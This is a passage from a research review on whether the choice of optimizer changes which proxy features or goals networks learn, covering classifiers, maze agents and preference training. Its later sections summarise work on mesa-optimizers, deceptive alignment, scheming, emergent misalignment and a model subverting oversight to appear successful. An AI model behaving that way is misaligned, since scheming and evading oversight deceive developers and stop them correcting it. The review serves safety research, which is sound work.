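When the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually was, ordinary training produced agents that pursued it unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked with even less. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough even for ordinary training. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

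Regret is hard to measure because it requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. When the researchers computed regret exactly, agents trained with ACCEL largely avoided the proxy in all three environments at every share above zero. When they instead estimated the best possible reward as the highest an agent had earned so far, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the regret in those levels and selected them too rarely.

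The regret-based methods also failed when they started without any levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, unless ACCEL's changes to levels could create some. The theory assumes an ideal adversary, but a real adversary can only choose from levels it can reach.

### What a test of the optimizer would need

None of these five studies varied the optimizer. Langosco and colleagues used Adam throughout, and Shah and colleagues used RMSProp for CoinRun and Adam for the environments with monsters and trees. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how they selected levels but used PPO for every method. The studies show that environments, training history and chance can each change an agent's goal with the same optimizer, but they do not show that changing the optimizer would have a smaller effect.

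A direct test would train many agents with each of two optimizers and count how many pursue the proxy. Because the seed matters so much, a few agents per optimizer would not be enough. Suppose the true rates are p₁ = 20% with one optimizer and p₂ = 10% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of agents needed per optimizer is approximately

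n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With these rates, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 agents per optimizer. At 40 minutes per agent in the simplified maze, 400 agents would take about 270 GPU-hours. The original CoinRun agents took about 30 GPU-hours each, so the same test in CoinRun would take about 12,000 GPU-hours.

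With 100 agents per optimizer, the number Ramanauskas and Şimşek used in most conditions, a test would have the same power only if the difference were larger, such as 10% versus 25%. With ten per optimizer, the number of seeds Shah and colleagues used for CoinRun, a test could reliably detect only a very large effect.

The 270 GPU-hours cover one learning rate per optimizer. A fair test would need several, because the learning rate can change how much a classifier relies on a proxy. Testing five would take about 1,300 GPU-hours in total. The test would also have to compare agents that navigate equally well, because an agent that gets stuck reaches neither the proxy nor the intended goal.

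Some design choices could reduce the resources needed. Researchers could give both optimizers the same set of starting weights and training levels, so that fewer differences came from chance. They could also record how often each agent chooses the proxy over many test levels, which gives more information than a yes-or-no label. They could run a short pilot to find a share of distinguishing levels at which some agents learn the proxy and others don't. In the maze with cheese in the corner, that share is probably below 10% with ordinary training.

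## Why experiments on the same benchmarks disagree

On CivilComments, Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam 26 points ahead of SGD in worst-group accuracy, while Naganuma and colleagues found adaptive methods 13 to 17 points behind. Both groups fine-tuned pretrained language models with the ordinary training loss, so the disagreement must come from the details of their protocols.

### CivilComments, line by line

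| Choice | Vasudeva and colleagues | Naganuma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | BERT-base | DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT |
| Learning rate, SGD | 10⁻³ only | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |
| Learning rate, Adam | 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |
| SGD momentum | 0 or 0.9 | 0 to 0.99999 |
| Adam's ε | Not stated | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ |
| Weight decay | 0 or 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² |
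| Batch size | 32 | 16 |
| Settings tried per optimizer | 4 | 543 to 594 |
| Choice of final model | Best worst-group accuracy on validation data | Best test accuracy, or the ten best on validation data |
| Repeated runs | 4 | None on this benchmark |
| Measure | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |

The two studies' results differ most for Adam, which scored 70% in the first and between 33% and 47% in the second. SGD scored 44% in the first study and between 49% and 60% in the second, depending on the type of momentum and how the researchers chose the model.

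Several of the differences, including the rule for choosing the final model, could not have reversed the result. Naganuma and colleagues describe their validation rule as worst-group accuracy in one place and overall accuracy in another. But the best test score among their 554 Adam runs was only 46.8%, so they could not have found a better model among those runs with any rule. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 26-point gap in the first study is far larger than the spread between runs (4.2 points for SGD and 2.2 for Adam).

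The learning rate schedule changes the size of the gap but not its direction, since momentum SGD beat Adam under all eight schedules in the second study. The wide range for ε should have helped Adam, since a larger ε moved its accuracy towards that of momentum SGD. Weight decay is probably unimportant too, because Vasudeva and colleagues ended up using none and the other study's range started near zero.

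The learning rates are a more plausible cause. Naganuma and colleagues gave every optimizer the same range and drew the initial values uniformly from it. If they drew on a linear scale, only 0.1% of the range was between 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, where Adam did well in the other study, and 90% was above 10⁻³. On a logarithmic scale, the same region would have made up 10% of the range. If all 554 runs had been drawn uniformly on a linear scale, fewer than one would be expected to fall in that region. The search concentrated on values that had worked in earlier runs, so it may have included more.

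The Adam models in that study were about as accurate overall as the SGD models, but this does not prove that the search had found good settings for Adam. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so a model that called every comment harmless would have high overall accuracy and score 0% on toxic comments that mention a religion.

The first study may have used poor settings for SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues took Adam's learning rates from earlier work on group robustness, but they tried only one learning rate for SGD and ended up using SGD without momentum. They also report an average that weights every group equally, so it does not show whether the two optimizers were equally accurate on ordinary comments.

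The difference in pretrained models could also have reversed the result, because BERT-base and DistilBERT start fine-tuning with different features. The two papers may define the groups differently too. Naganuma and colleagues used the version of the benchmark with eight demographic identities, while the other paper does not specify how it divided the comments. A finer division usually lowers worst-group accuracy, but it would have to affect the two optimizers very differently to change which one scores higher.

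Fine-tuning both models with both optimizers, and searching learning rates on a logarithmic scale, would separate the two main explanations, which are the learning rate search and the pretrained model. If Adam did better with both models, the search in the earlier experiments would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If each optimizer did better with the same model as before, the cause would be the pretrained model.

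### Equal loss, equal accuracy or equal tuning

Adam often reduces the training loss faster than SGD, so comparing the two after the same number of steps can mean comparing networks at different stages of learning. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore reported their staircase experiment both at the lowest training loss that the two optimizers had in common and at the end of training. Adam's lead in test accuracy was larger at the end for all four kinds of starting weights:

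| Starting weights | Adam's lead at equal training loss | Adam's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Normal, scale 0.1 | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Normal, scale 1 | 8.3 points | 9.7 points |

Equal loss is an imperfect standard for comparing optimizers, because a network can lower its loss without learning anything new. Doubling all its outputs leaves its predicted classes unchanged but reduces the logistic loss on an example with a margin of 2 from 0.127 to 0.018. An optimizer that enlarges the weights quickly can therefore reach the target loss at an earlier stage of feature learning.

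Comparing models with similar accuracy on data like the training set avoids this problem. On CivilComments, Naganuma and colleagues averaged the results of all models in the highest band of this accuracy, and momentum SGD led Adam by 21 points (44.8% to 23.6%). This lead was larger than in either of their other comparisons, so differences in overall accuracy do not explain why Adam did worse in their study.

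Giving two optimizers the same number of tuning runs favours the one with fewer settings, unless the extra settings stay at good defaults. In the same search, plain SGD had two main settings, the learning rate and weight decay, while Adam had those two plus β₁, β₂ and ε. If the runs had formed a regular grid, SGD's 594 runs would have covered about 24 values of each setting, but Adam's 554 only three or four.

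### Peak or final accuracy

In the two-component linear model described earlier, gradient flow and Muon differ during training but end with identical weights. Their final accuracy would therefore be the same, but their peak accuracy on conflicting examples would differ greatly. Two perfectly run studies could disagree because one reports peak accuracy and the other reports final accuracy.

Dragutinović and colleagues compared faint and bright pixels using peak accuracy. Their finding that models trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel does not depend on peak accuracy, because they measured it at the end of training.

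The stopping time can also favour one optimizer on natural images. On PACS and VLCS, two of the image benchmarks in the study by Naganuma and colleagues, stopping early kept SGD's accuracy on the shifted test data from falling but made less difference to Adam's. Reporting only the accuracy at the end of training would therefore understate what SGD can reach on these benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, measuring early would instead hide Adam's advantage, which came from memorization late in training.

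### Choosing models with or without conflicting examples

Vasudeva and colleagues chose their benchmark models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the proxy and labelling it. Choosing models this way is common. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even methods designed to work without group labels in training have been tuned on validation data rich in conflicting examples.

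Tuning without group labels can change results by more than most differences between optimizers. In experiments by Puli and colleagues on CelebA, it lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training with Adam by about 15 points.

The rule for selecting models changes the scores more often than it changes which type of optimizer does better. Naganuma and colleagues selected models by test accuracy and by validation accuracy on 12 tasks, and the same type of optimizer did better under both rules on all but one. The exception was Colored MNIST with the small network, where adaptive methods had a large lead with selection by test accuracy but none with selection by validation accuracy.

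Choosing with conflicting examples shows how well an optimizer can do when someone knows the proxy and tunes against it, while choosing without them shows what a developer would get if nobody had noticed the proxy. The second result usually matters more for safety, since a developer who has labelled the proxy can also retrain the last layer.

### What the network uses and what it represents

Retraining the last layer on balanced data can reveal differences between optimizers that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with SGD and Adam on one version of the stacked images of digits and vehicles. Both optimizers gave a worst-group accuracy near zero, but Adam led by more than 21 points in decoded accuracy, which is measured after the retraining. Whether Adam appears to have a large advantage or none depends on which measure is used.

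Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier tested how well a network represents a feature that it doesn't use in its predictions. They put a 0 or 1 in the top half of each image as the proxy. The bottom half held the intended feature, which was harder to distinguish: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the proxy matched every training label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but retraining the last layer made it high for the digits and the clothing. Retraining worked less well for the vehicles, where the intended feature was much more complex than the proxy.

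When the proxy matched only 95% or 99% of the labels, decoded accuracy was close to that of a network trained without the proxy, even for vehicles. Vasudeva and colleagues trained SGD networks on the same kind of images and got much lower decoded accuracy, so the choice of network or settings may explain part of the gap between SGD and Adam.

The data used to retrain the last layer also matter. Kirichenko and colleagues found that images held out from training worked significantly better than reused training images. To make the result more stable, they retrained the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

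Even retraining only the last layer favours some features over others. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies linear probes, which are linear models fitted to a network's frozen features. A probe trained by gradient descent tends towards the largest L2 margin, meaning it separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. A feature that varies widely needs smaller weights than one that varies little, so the probe tends to favour it.

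Suppose the features vary along several uncorrelated directions. If λₖ is the variance along direction k, and vₖ is how strongly the probe relies on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the squared size of the probe's weights is

cost = Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

Relying on a direction with variance 9 takes a ninth of the squared weight norm needed to rely equally on one with variance 1. Whitening, which requires no information about the proxy, removes the correlations between features and rescales every direction to the same variance, so relying equally on any direction takes the same norm.

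Holstege and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data in which the proxy was five times as large as the intended feature and matched 90% of the labels. Their theorem applies as the number of examples grows, with more noise coordinates than examples. With these values, the whitened probe gives the intended feature a weight of about 0.97, and the proxy contributes about 0.02 to the output. Making the proxy larger does not change its contribution, because whitening cancels its scale.

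On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe by 13.5 points, averaged over ten seeds. It scored 23.6 points higher than standardization, which rescales each coordinate but leaves the correlations in place. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

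These results make decoded accuracy harder to compare between optimizers. On Waterbirds, whitening helped even when the probe's training data were balanced, so a probe without whitening can underestimate what a network represents. If Adam produces features with more even variances than SGD does, Adam could score higher on such a probe even if both networks contain the same information. Repeating the decoding experiments with whitened features would show how much of Adam's 11-to-23-point advantage remains.

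### What pretraining leaves to the optimizer

Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods designed to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as group DRO, on six datasets. After they retrained the last layer, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points. Pretraining and architecture had a much larger effect. With ordinary training and a retrained last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91% for the usual ResNet-50 and 97% for ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained image network.

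They also found that, across networks, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly linearly with accuracy on ordinary test data. In their experiments, networks that were more accurate overall usually also represented the intended feature better. Two of the datasets, satellite photographs and chest X-rays, look very different from the photographs used for pretraining, so good results on them are harder to explain as features carried over from pretraining.

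They compared training methods, not optimizers, so the limit of one or two points may not apply to the difference between SGD and Adam. But their results suggest why that difference might be small in pretrained models. If the model already learned the intended feature in pretraining, the fine-tuning optimizer mainly affects how much weight the feature gets.

Some of the optimizer comparisons fit this explanation. Adam had a large advantage in decoded accuracy when networks started with random weights, but its advantage was less than two points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the networks were pretrained. These are different measures, however, and Vasudeva and colleagues did not report decoded accuracy for the pretrained networks.

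Two results fit this explanation less well. On MultiNLI, Adam led by 13 points although both optimizers started from the same pretrained BERT, so fine-tuning can still change a model a great deal. Retraining the last layer of each model would show whether Adam had improved the features or only how the last layer weighted them. On the Backgrounds Challenge, momentum SGD did better than Adam when Naganuma and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a large set of photographs, so a random start does not always favour Adam.

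The optimizer used in pretraining may also have influenced which features formed. Comparisons that start from the same pretrained weights cannot detect this effect. They measure how much the choice of optimizer matters in fine-tuning, which could be little even if it mattered in pretraining.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following protocol would compare SGD and Adam on a benchmark with a known proxy:

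1. Give both optimizers the same data, group definitions and starting weights. Run the comparison once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and repeat it with a weaker and a stronger proxy.
2. Fix SGD's momentum at 0.9 and Adam's β₁, β₂ and ε at their defaults, so that each optimizer has two settings to tune, the learning rate and weight decay. Draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale from a range suited to each optimizer, and widen the range if the best value lies at its edge.
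3. Try 60 random settings per optimizer. If 5% of the settings in the range are good, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.
4. Save the network at regular intervals. Choose a setting and stopping time by overall validation accuracy, without using group labels, and then choose again by worst-group validation accuracy.
5. Train each chosen setting again with 20 new random seeds.
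6. Score these networks on test data that played no part in the selection. Report overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy, accuracy with the proxy removed, and decoded accuracy with and without whitening. Give the scores both at the chosen stopping time and at the end of training.

The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on how much results vary between runs. With the variation that Vasudeva and colleagues found on CivilComments, 20 runs per optimizer give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With four runs per optimizer, the true difference would have to be about 7 points to have the same chance of being detected.

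The protocol takes 120 tuning runs and up to 80 final comparison runs for each combination of benchmark, type of starting weights and proxy strength. This is modest compared with the 2,854 models that Naganuma and colleagues trained on CivilComments alone. If one optimizer leads under both selection rules at similar overall accuracy, the result supports a claim about the optimizer on that benchmark. If the leader changes with the rule, the two results should be reported separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

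## Whether the findings carry over to the goals of language models

A classifier's proxy is a feature of its input, while a goal has to guide a language model's behaviour across many kinds of input. For the findings to carry over, the biases that favour one feature over another must also favour some goals over others. The main arguments that this happens date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly concern gradient-based training in general rather than the differences between SGD, Adam and Muon.

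### Why training might favour a proxy goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a network that searches internally for plans that score well on some objective. Training selects a mesa-optimizer by its behaviour, so its internal objective only has to produce good results on the training data. If an agent earns reward for reaching doors and every door in training is red, "reach something red" works as well as "reach a door".

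A model may learn a proxy because training tends to favour simple solutions. Many proxy objectives fit the training data, so at least one is probably simpler than the intended objective. A model may also learn a proxy because the proxy is useful earlier in training. A cleaning robot, for example, has to learn how to sweep up dust before it gains anything from learning how sweeping contributes to a clean room. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect such systems to become good at pursuing proxies first and possibly adopt the intended objective later. A robot that learned only the proxy might scatter the dust again so that it could keep sweeping.

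Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training method to have a simplicity bias. This expectation is a reason to worry about proxies whichever optimizer is used, so it doesn't help in choosing between optimizers.

The choice of optimizer could matter more late in training. According to *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, the pressure to correct a proxy fades as the proxy approaches the intended goal. If the two agree in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% can correct the model. Suppose the weight that would correct the proxy has a gradient of g in one batch out of 100 and zero in the others. On average, SGD moves it at 1% of the speed of a weight with a gradient of g in every batch. Adam divides the average gradient, 0.01g, by the square root of the average squared gradient, √(0.01g²) = 0.1g, so it moves the weight at 10% of the speed of one with a constant gradient. Adam would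 therefore correct the proxy sooner relative to its other learning, but it would also speed up any weights that just memorize the 1% of cases where the proxy and the goal disagree.

Changing the training data can restore the pressure to learn the intended goal under any optimizer. If a model has learned to take round red things off trees instead of picking apples, its trainers can add examples with red ornaments, light bulbs and tomatoes. But the same essay warns that a model that only pretends to share the intended goal would also do well on these examples.

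### Which goal is nearest

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith puts the probability of such scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

In one argument, Carlsmith considers a model that already understands its training process but has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. Training will tend to change the goal, and Carlsmith asks which maximum-reward goal is easiest to reach. Suppose the model wants round gold objects in the current episode, but the reward is for gold coins. Training could narrow the goal to gold coins, or it could extend the goal to round gold objects over all future time, so that the model collects coins now to avoid further changes to its goals.

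Many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may well be close to the model's current goal. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards the rewarded goal, and its habits are aimed at the current episode. Gradient-based training also changes the model in small steps, and a model that is only partly a schemer may earn no extra reward. Carlsmith finds the argument that training could lead to scheming worrying but not decisive.

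The optimizer can affect which goal is "nearest". Carlsmith describes the easiest change as roughly the direction in which reward rises most steeply. That direction depends on how one measures the size of a change to the weights, and each optimizer implicitly uses its own measure. Suppose one goal requires changing a single weight by 3, and another requires changing 100 weights by 0.5 each. The first goal is nearer in the L2 norm, which corresponds to gradient descent (a distance of 3 versus 5), but the second is nearer in the L∞ norm, which corresponds to sign descent (0.5 versus 3). Two optimizers could therefore lead the same model to different goals. Predicting which goals would require knowing how the weights encode them.

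### Simple to describe or simple to encode

A goal that can be described in a few words may still take many weights to encode. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that would reproduce a network's algorithm from the number of weights the network uses for it. Because a network has a limited number of weights, there is a clear reason to expect training to favor algorithms that use fewer of them, but no such direct reason to expect it to favor algorithms with shorter equivalent programs.

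The possible savings in weights also look tiny. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, then each concept takes about a million weights at most, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to appear honest.

For a concept the model already has, the relevant measure of simplicity is how much extra information it takes to make that concept a goal. Carlsmith imagines a goal as a pointer to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. Identifying one takes about 50 bits which, at one weight per bit, is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. A simplicity bias would have to be very sensitive for such a small difference to determine the goal.

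If training strongly favored simple goals, it could also produce strange ones. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal to encode, a model trained to collect gold coins might learn that goal instead. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, partly because the path that training takes probably matters. Scheming requires extra reasoning each time the model acts, and Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, though perhaps neither matters much.

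The classifier results are hard to apply for the same reason. In those experiments, a feature is simpler if it needs a less complicated decision boundary, and dominant if it has a larger singular value or a brighter pixel. Researchers would need a comparable measure of simplicity or dominance for "be honest" and "seem honest" before they could predict which goal SGD or Muon would favour.

### How language models differ from the classifiers

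A language model starts fine-tuning with features it learned from a huge amount of text. As with pretrained classifiers, the fine-tuning optimizer may mainly reweight these features, so experiments that train networks from random starting weights are more relevant to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

Developers also train language models in several stages, usually pretraining them on text, fine-tuning them on example answers, and then training them on human preferences or other rewards. They can use a different optimizer or learning rate at each stage, and each later stage starts with what the model has already learned, much as maze agents kept preferences from earlier goals.

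In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from answers it generates itself, so a small early preference can change its later training data. This could magnify a difference between optimizers or erase it. The reward often comes from another model trained on human comparisons of answers, and that model may have learned a proxy too. If it has, an optimizer that makes the language model follow the reward more closely would also make it follow the proxy more closely.

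Finally, researchers usually have to infer a model's goal from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward when a lamp turns on, which always happens ten seconds after someone presses a button. An agent whose goal is light would behave the same in training as one whose goal is to press the button. Researchers could tell them apart by disconnecting the button, just as they can expose a shortcut in Waterbirds by changing the background. It is much harder to design a test that separates a goal such as "appear helpful" from the intended goal.

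### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code and the model began giving malicious responses to unrelated prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

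Emergent misalignment does not require a large model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, compared with 32 billion in earlier work. The misaligned models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in the earlier work, so the misalignment is not just a sign of a damaged model.

Insecure code fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general". The broad rule may be easier to learn if the pretrained model already represents bad behaviour as a general trait, because the narrow rule also has to restrict that trait to code. The linear model from the theory of implicit bias shows how this could work. Suppose a general trait has size 2 on every prompt, and a coding feature has size 1 on coding prompts and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning uses only coding prompts and raises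 the output for bad behaviour from 0 to 1.

| Feature sizes on coding prompts | Output on other prompts, gradient descent | Output on other prompts, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| General trait 2, coding feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| General trait 1, coding feature 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

In this model, bad behaviour spreads under both optimizers. The sizes of the features determine under which optimizer it spreads more, as they did for proxies in classifiers. If the training data also included ordinary prompts with good answers, the model would have to output 0 on those prompts and would learn the narrow rule under both optimizers.

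The experiments also produced broad misbehaviour with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a fixed weight matrix, and rank 1 means the addition is the product of one column and one row of numbers. A column or a row has only one singular value, so Muon would have nothing to equalize within it. Broad misbehaviour can therefore arise from a change so small that Muon's main difference from gradient descent would disappear.

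### Proxies in preference training

Preference training provides more controlled evidence. People compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the model favour the kind of answer they prefer. If people tend to prefer longer or more agreeable answers, the model can learn length or agreement as a proxy for quality. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

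Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features. In this case, DPO is logistic regression on Δφ, the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other:

loss = −log σ(β θ·Δφ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is the change in the weights from the starting model, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose there is one intended feature and one proxy, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1. On average, the preferred answer has μ_c more of the intended feature and μ_s more of the proxy, and the product of the two differences averages ρ. When βθ·Δφ is small, the solution is approximately

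intended weight = (2/β) (μ_c − ρμ_s) / (1 − ρ²)

proxy weight = (2/β) (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

If μ_c = 0.5, μ_s = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the intended feature gets a weight of 0.40 and the proxy gets 0.20, in units of 2/β. The proxy's weight is zero only if μ_s = ρμ_c, meaning that preferred answers have more of the proxy only because it is correlated with the intended feature.

More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because the averages stay the same. Changing the optimizer does not help either if training converges, because this problem has only one solution.

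Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the proxy. A coin flip determines which answer is labeled as preferred, so the proxy does not help predict the label in these pairs. If ties make up half the data and their proxy differences also have an average square of 1, the proxy's weight in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.09, and the intended feature's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

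The researchers tested this on a language model that had to choose the better of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance and rating, but in the training data it also correlated with features such as building age and lobby size. On test data with these correlations reversed, ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87%. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed at 92%.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a different version of the task in *Selective Tie Learning*. They used AdamW to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 comparisons, both with and without 2,000 ties. The ties raised accuracy on reversed correlations from 30.5% to 95.3%. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 12.7% to about 82%.

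Moya and colleagues also found that fewer ties can be enough. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores the two answers equally, so they picked the ties on which the model's scores differed most. With 500 ties chosen this way, the Llama model reached 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random.

An exact solution to the simpler weighted-sum model confirms that the optimizer did not cause that model to rely on the proxy. Moya and colleagues trained the model with Newton's method until its gradient was practically zero. It still scored only 71.0% on test data where the proxies carried no information, and adding ties raised its score to 81.1%.

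In these experiments, changing the data but not the optimizer produced a 65-point gain with Llama. This is much larger than most gaps between optimizers on classification benchmarks, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The researchers also knew the proxy and could change it without affecting answer quality, which would be much harder with ordinary human preferences.

### When ties are not enough

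Adding ties works less well once a model has learned the proxy. When Moya and colleagues continued training a Llama model that had learned it, using all 2,000 ties, the model reached 80.2% on reversed correlations, compared with 95.3% for one trained with them from the start.

The average squared difference between a model's scores for equally good hotels was 27.4 without ties in training, 0.5 when training included ties from the beginning, and 32.8 after continued training. The continued model made better choices, but its scores remained highly sensitive to irrelevant details. Accuracy alone would therefore have understated the strength of the proxy.

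Training on ties can also reduce performance. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more of a particular emoji than unsafe ones. Using every tie raised accuracy when this correlation was reversed to 75.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made models worse at translation and summarization. Versions of DPO that explicitly allow for ties avoided this decline.

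The method depends on people recognizing when two answers are equally good. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of the two papers, gives "apparent success" as a proxy that might become dangerous. Most of the time, the best way to appear successful is to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a more capable model might appear successful by subverting oversight. In the comments, one of the post's authors agrees that ties cannot improve a model beyond the best available judgement of quality. If people can still mistake a bad answer for a good one after careful inspection, ties can make the model rely less on how good an answer looks at first glance, but not on how good it looks after inspection.

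Changing the training method instead of the data gives mixed results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares two preference methods, DPO and KTO, with fine-tuning on example answers. The preference methods could be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

### Choosing optimizers by the solutions they reach

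Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design optimizers to reach particular kinds of solution, not only to train quickly. They think this is especially useful for large pretrained models, because developers who fine-tune these models cannot change the architecture but can still change the optimizer.

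Their first example is forgetting in small networks trained on one pair of handwritten digits after another. A network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference. If this carried over to language models, an optimizer like Shampoo might help preserve an intended goal through later training, but it might equally preserve a proxy learned earlier.

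In Pascanu and colleagues' second example, the optimizer multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's current size. Small weights then hardly move, so many stay near zero, and a developer can remove them with little loss of accuracy. However, training converges more slowly and needs careful tuning. The researchers accept this for a sparser network, but these drawbacks would be far greater in pretraining a large language model than in their small experiments.

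They also acknowledge that reparameterizing a model's weights can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. They reply that a bias is sometimes easier to introduce through the optimizer, and that every training method has biases, so researchers should choose those biases deliberately.

An optimizer's effect is also hard to predict. Networks trained with Shampoo represented digits using fewer directions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. A simplified version of Muon, a related optimizer, had the opposite effect in the routing task used by Dragutinović and colleagues. Effects found in small networks may also shrink at scale, as the effect of batch noise on Muon-trained weights did in a language model.

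A developer can easily check for forgetting by retesting old tasks, or for sparsity by counting the weights near zero, and can switch optimizers if the result is disappointing. Choosing an optimizer for the goal it produces would require an equally dependable test of goals. Even in the hotel task, where the researchers knew the proxy, accuracy alone was not enough to tell whether the model had learned it.
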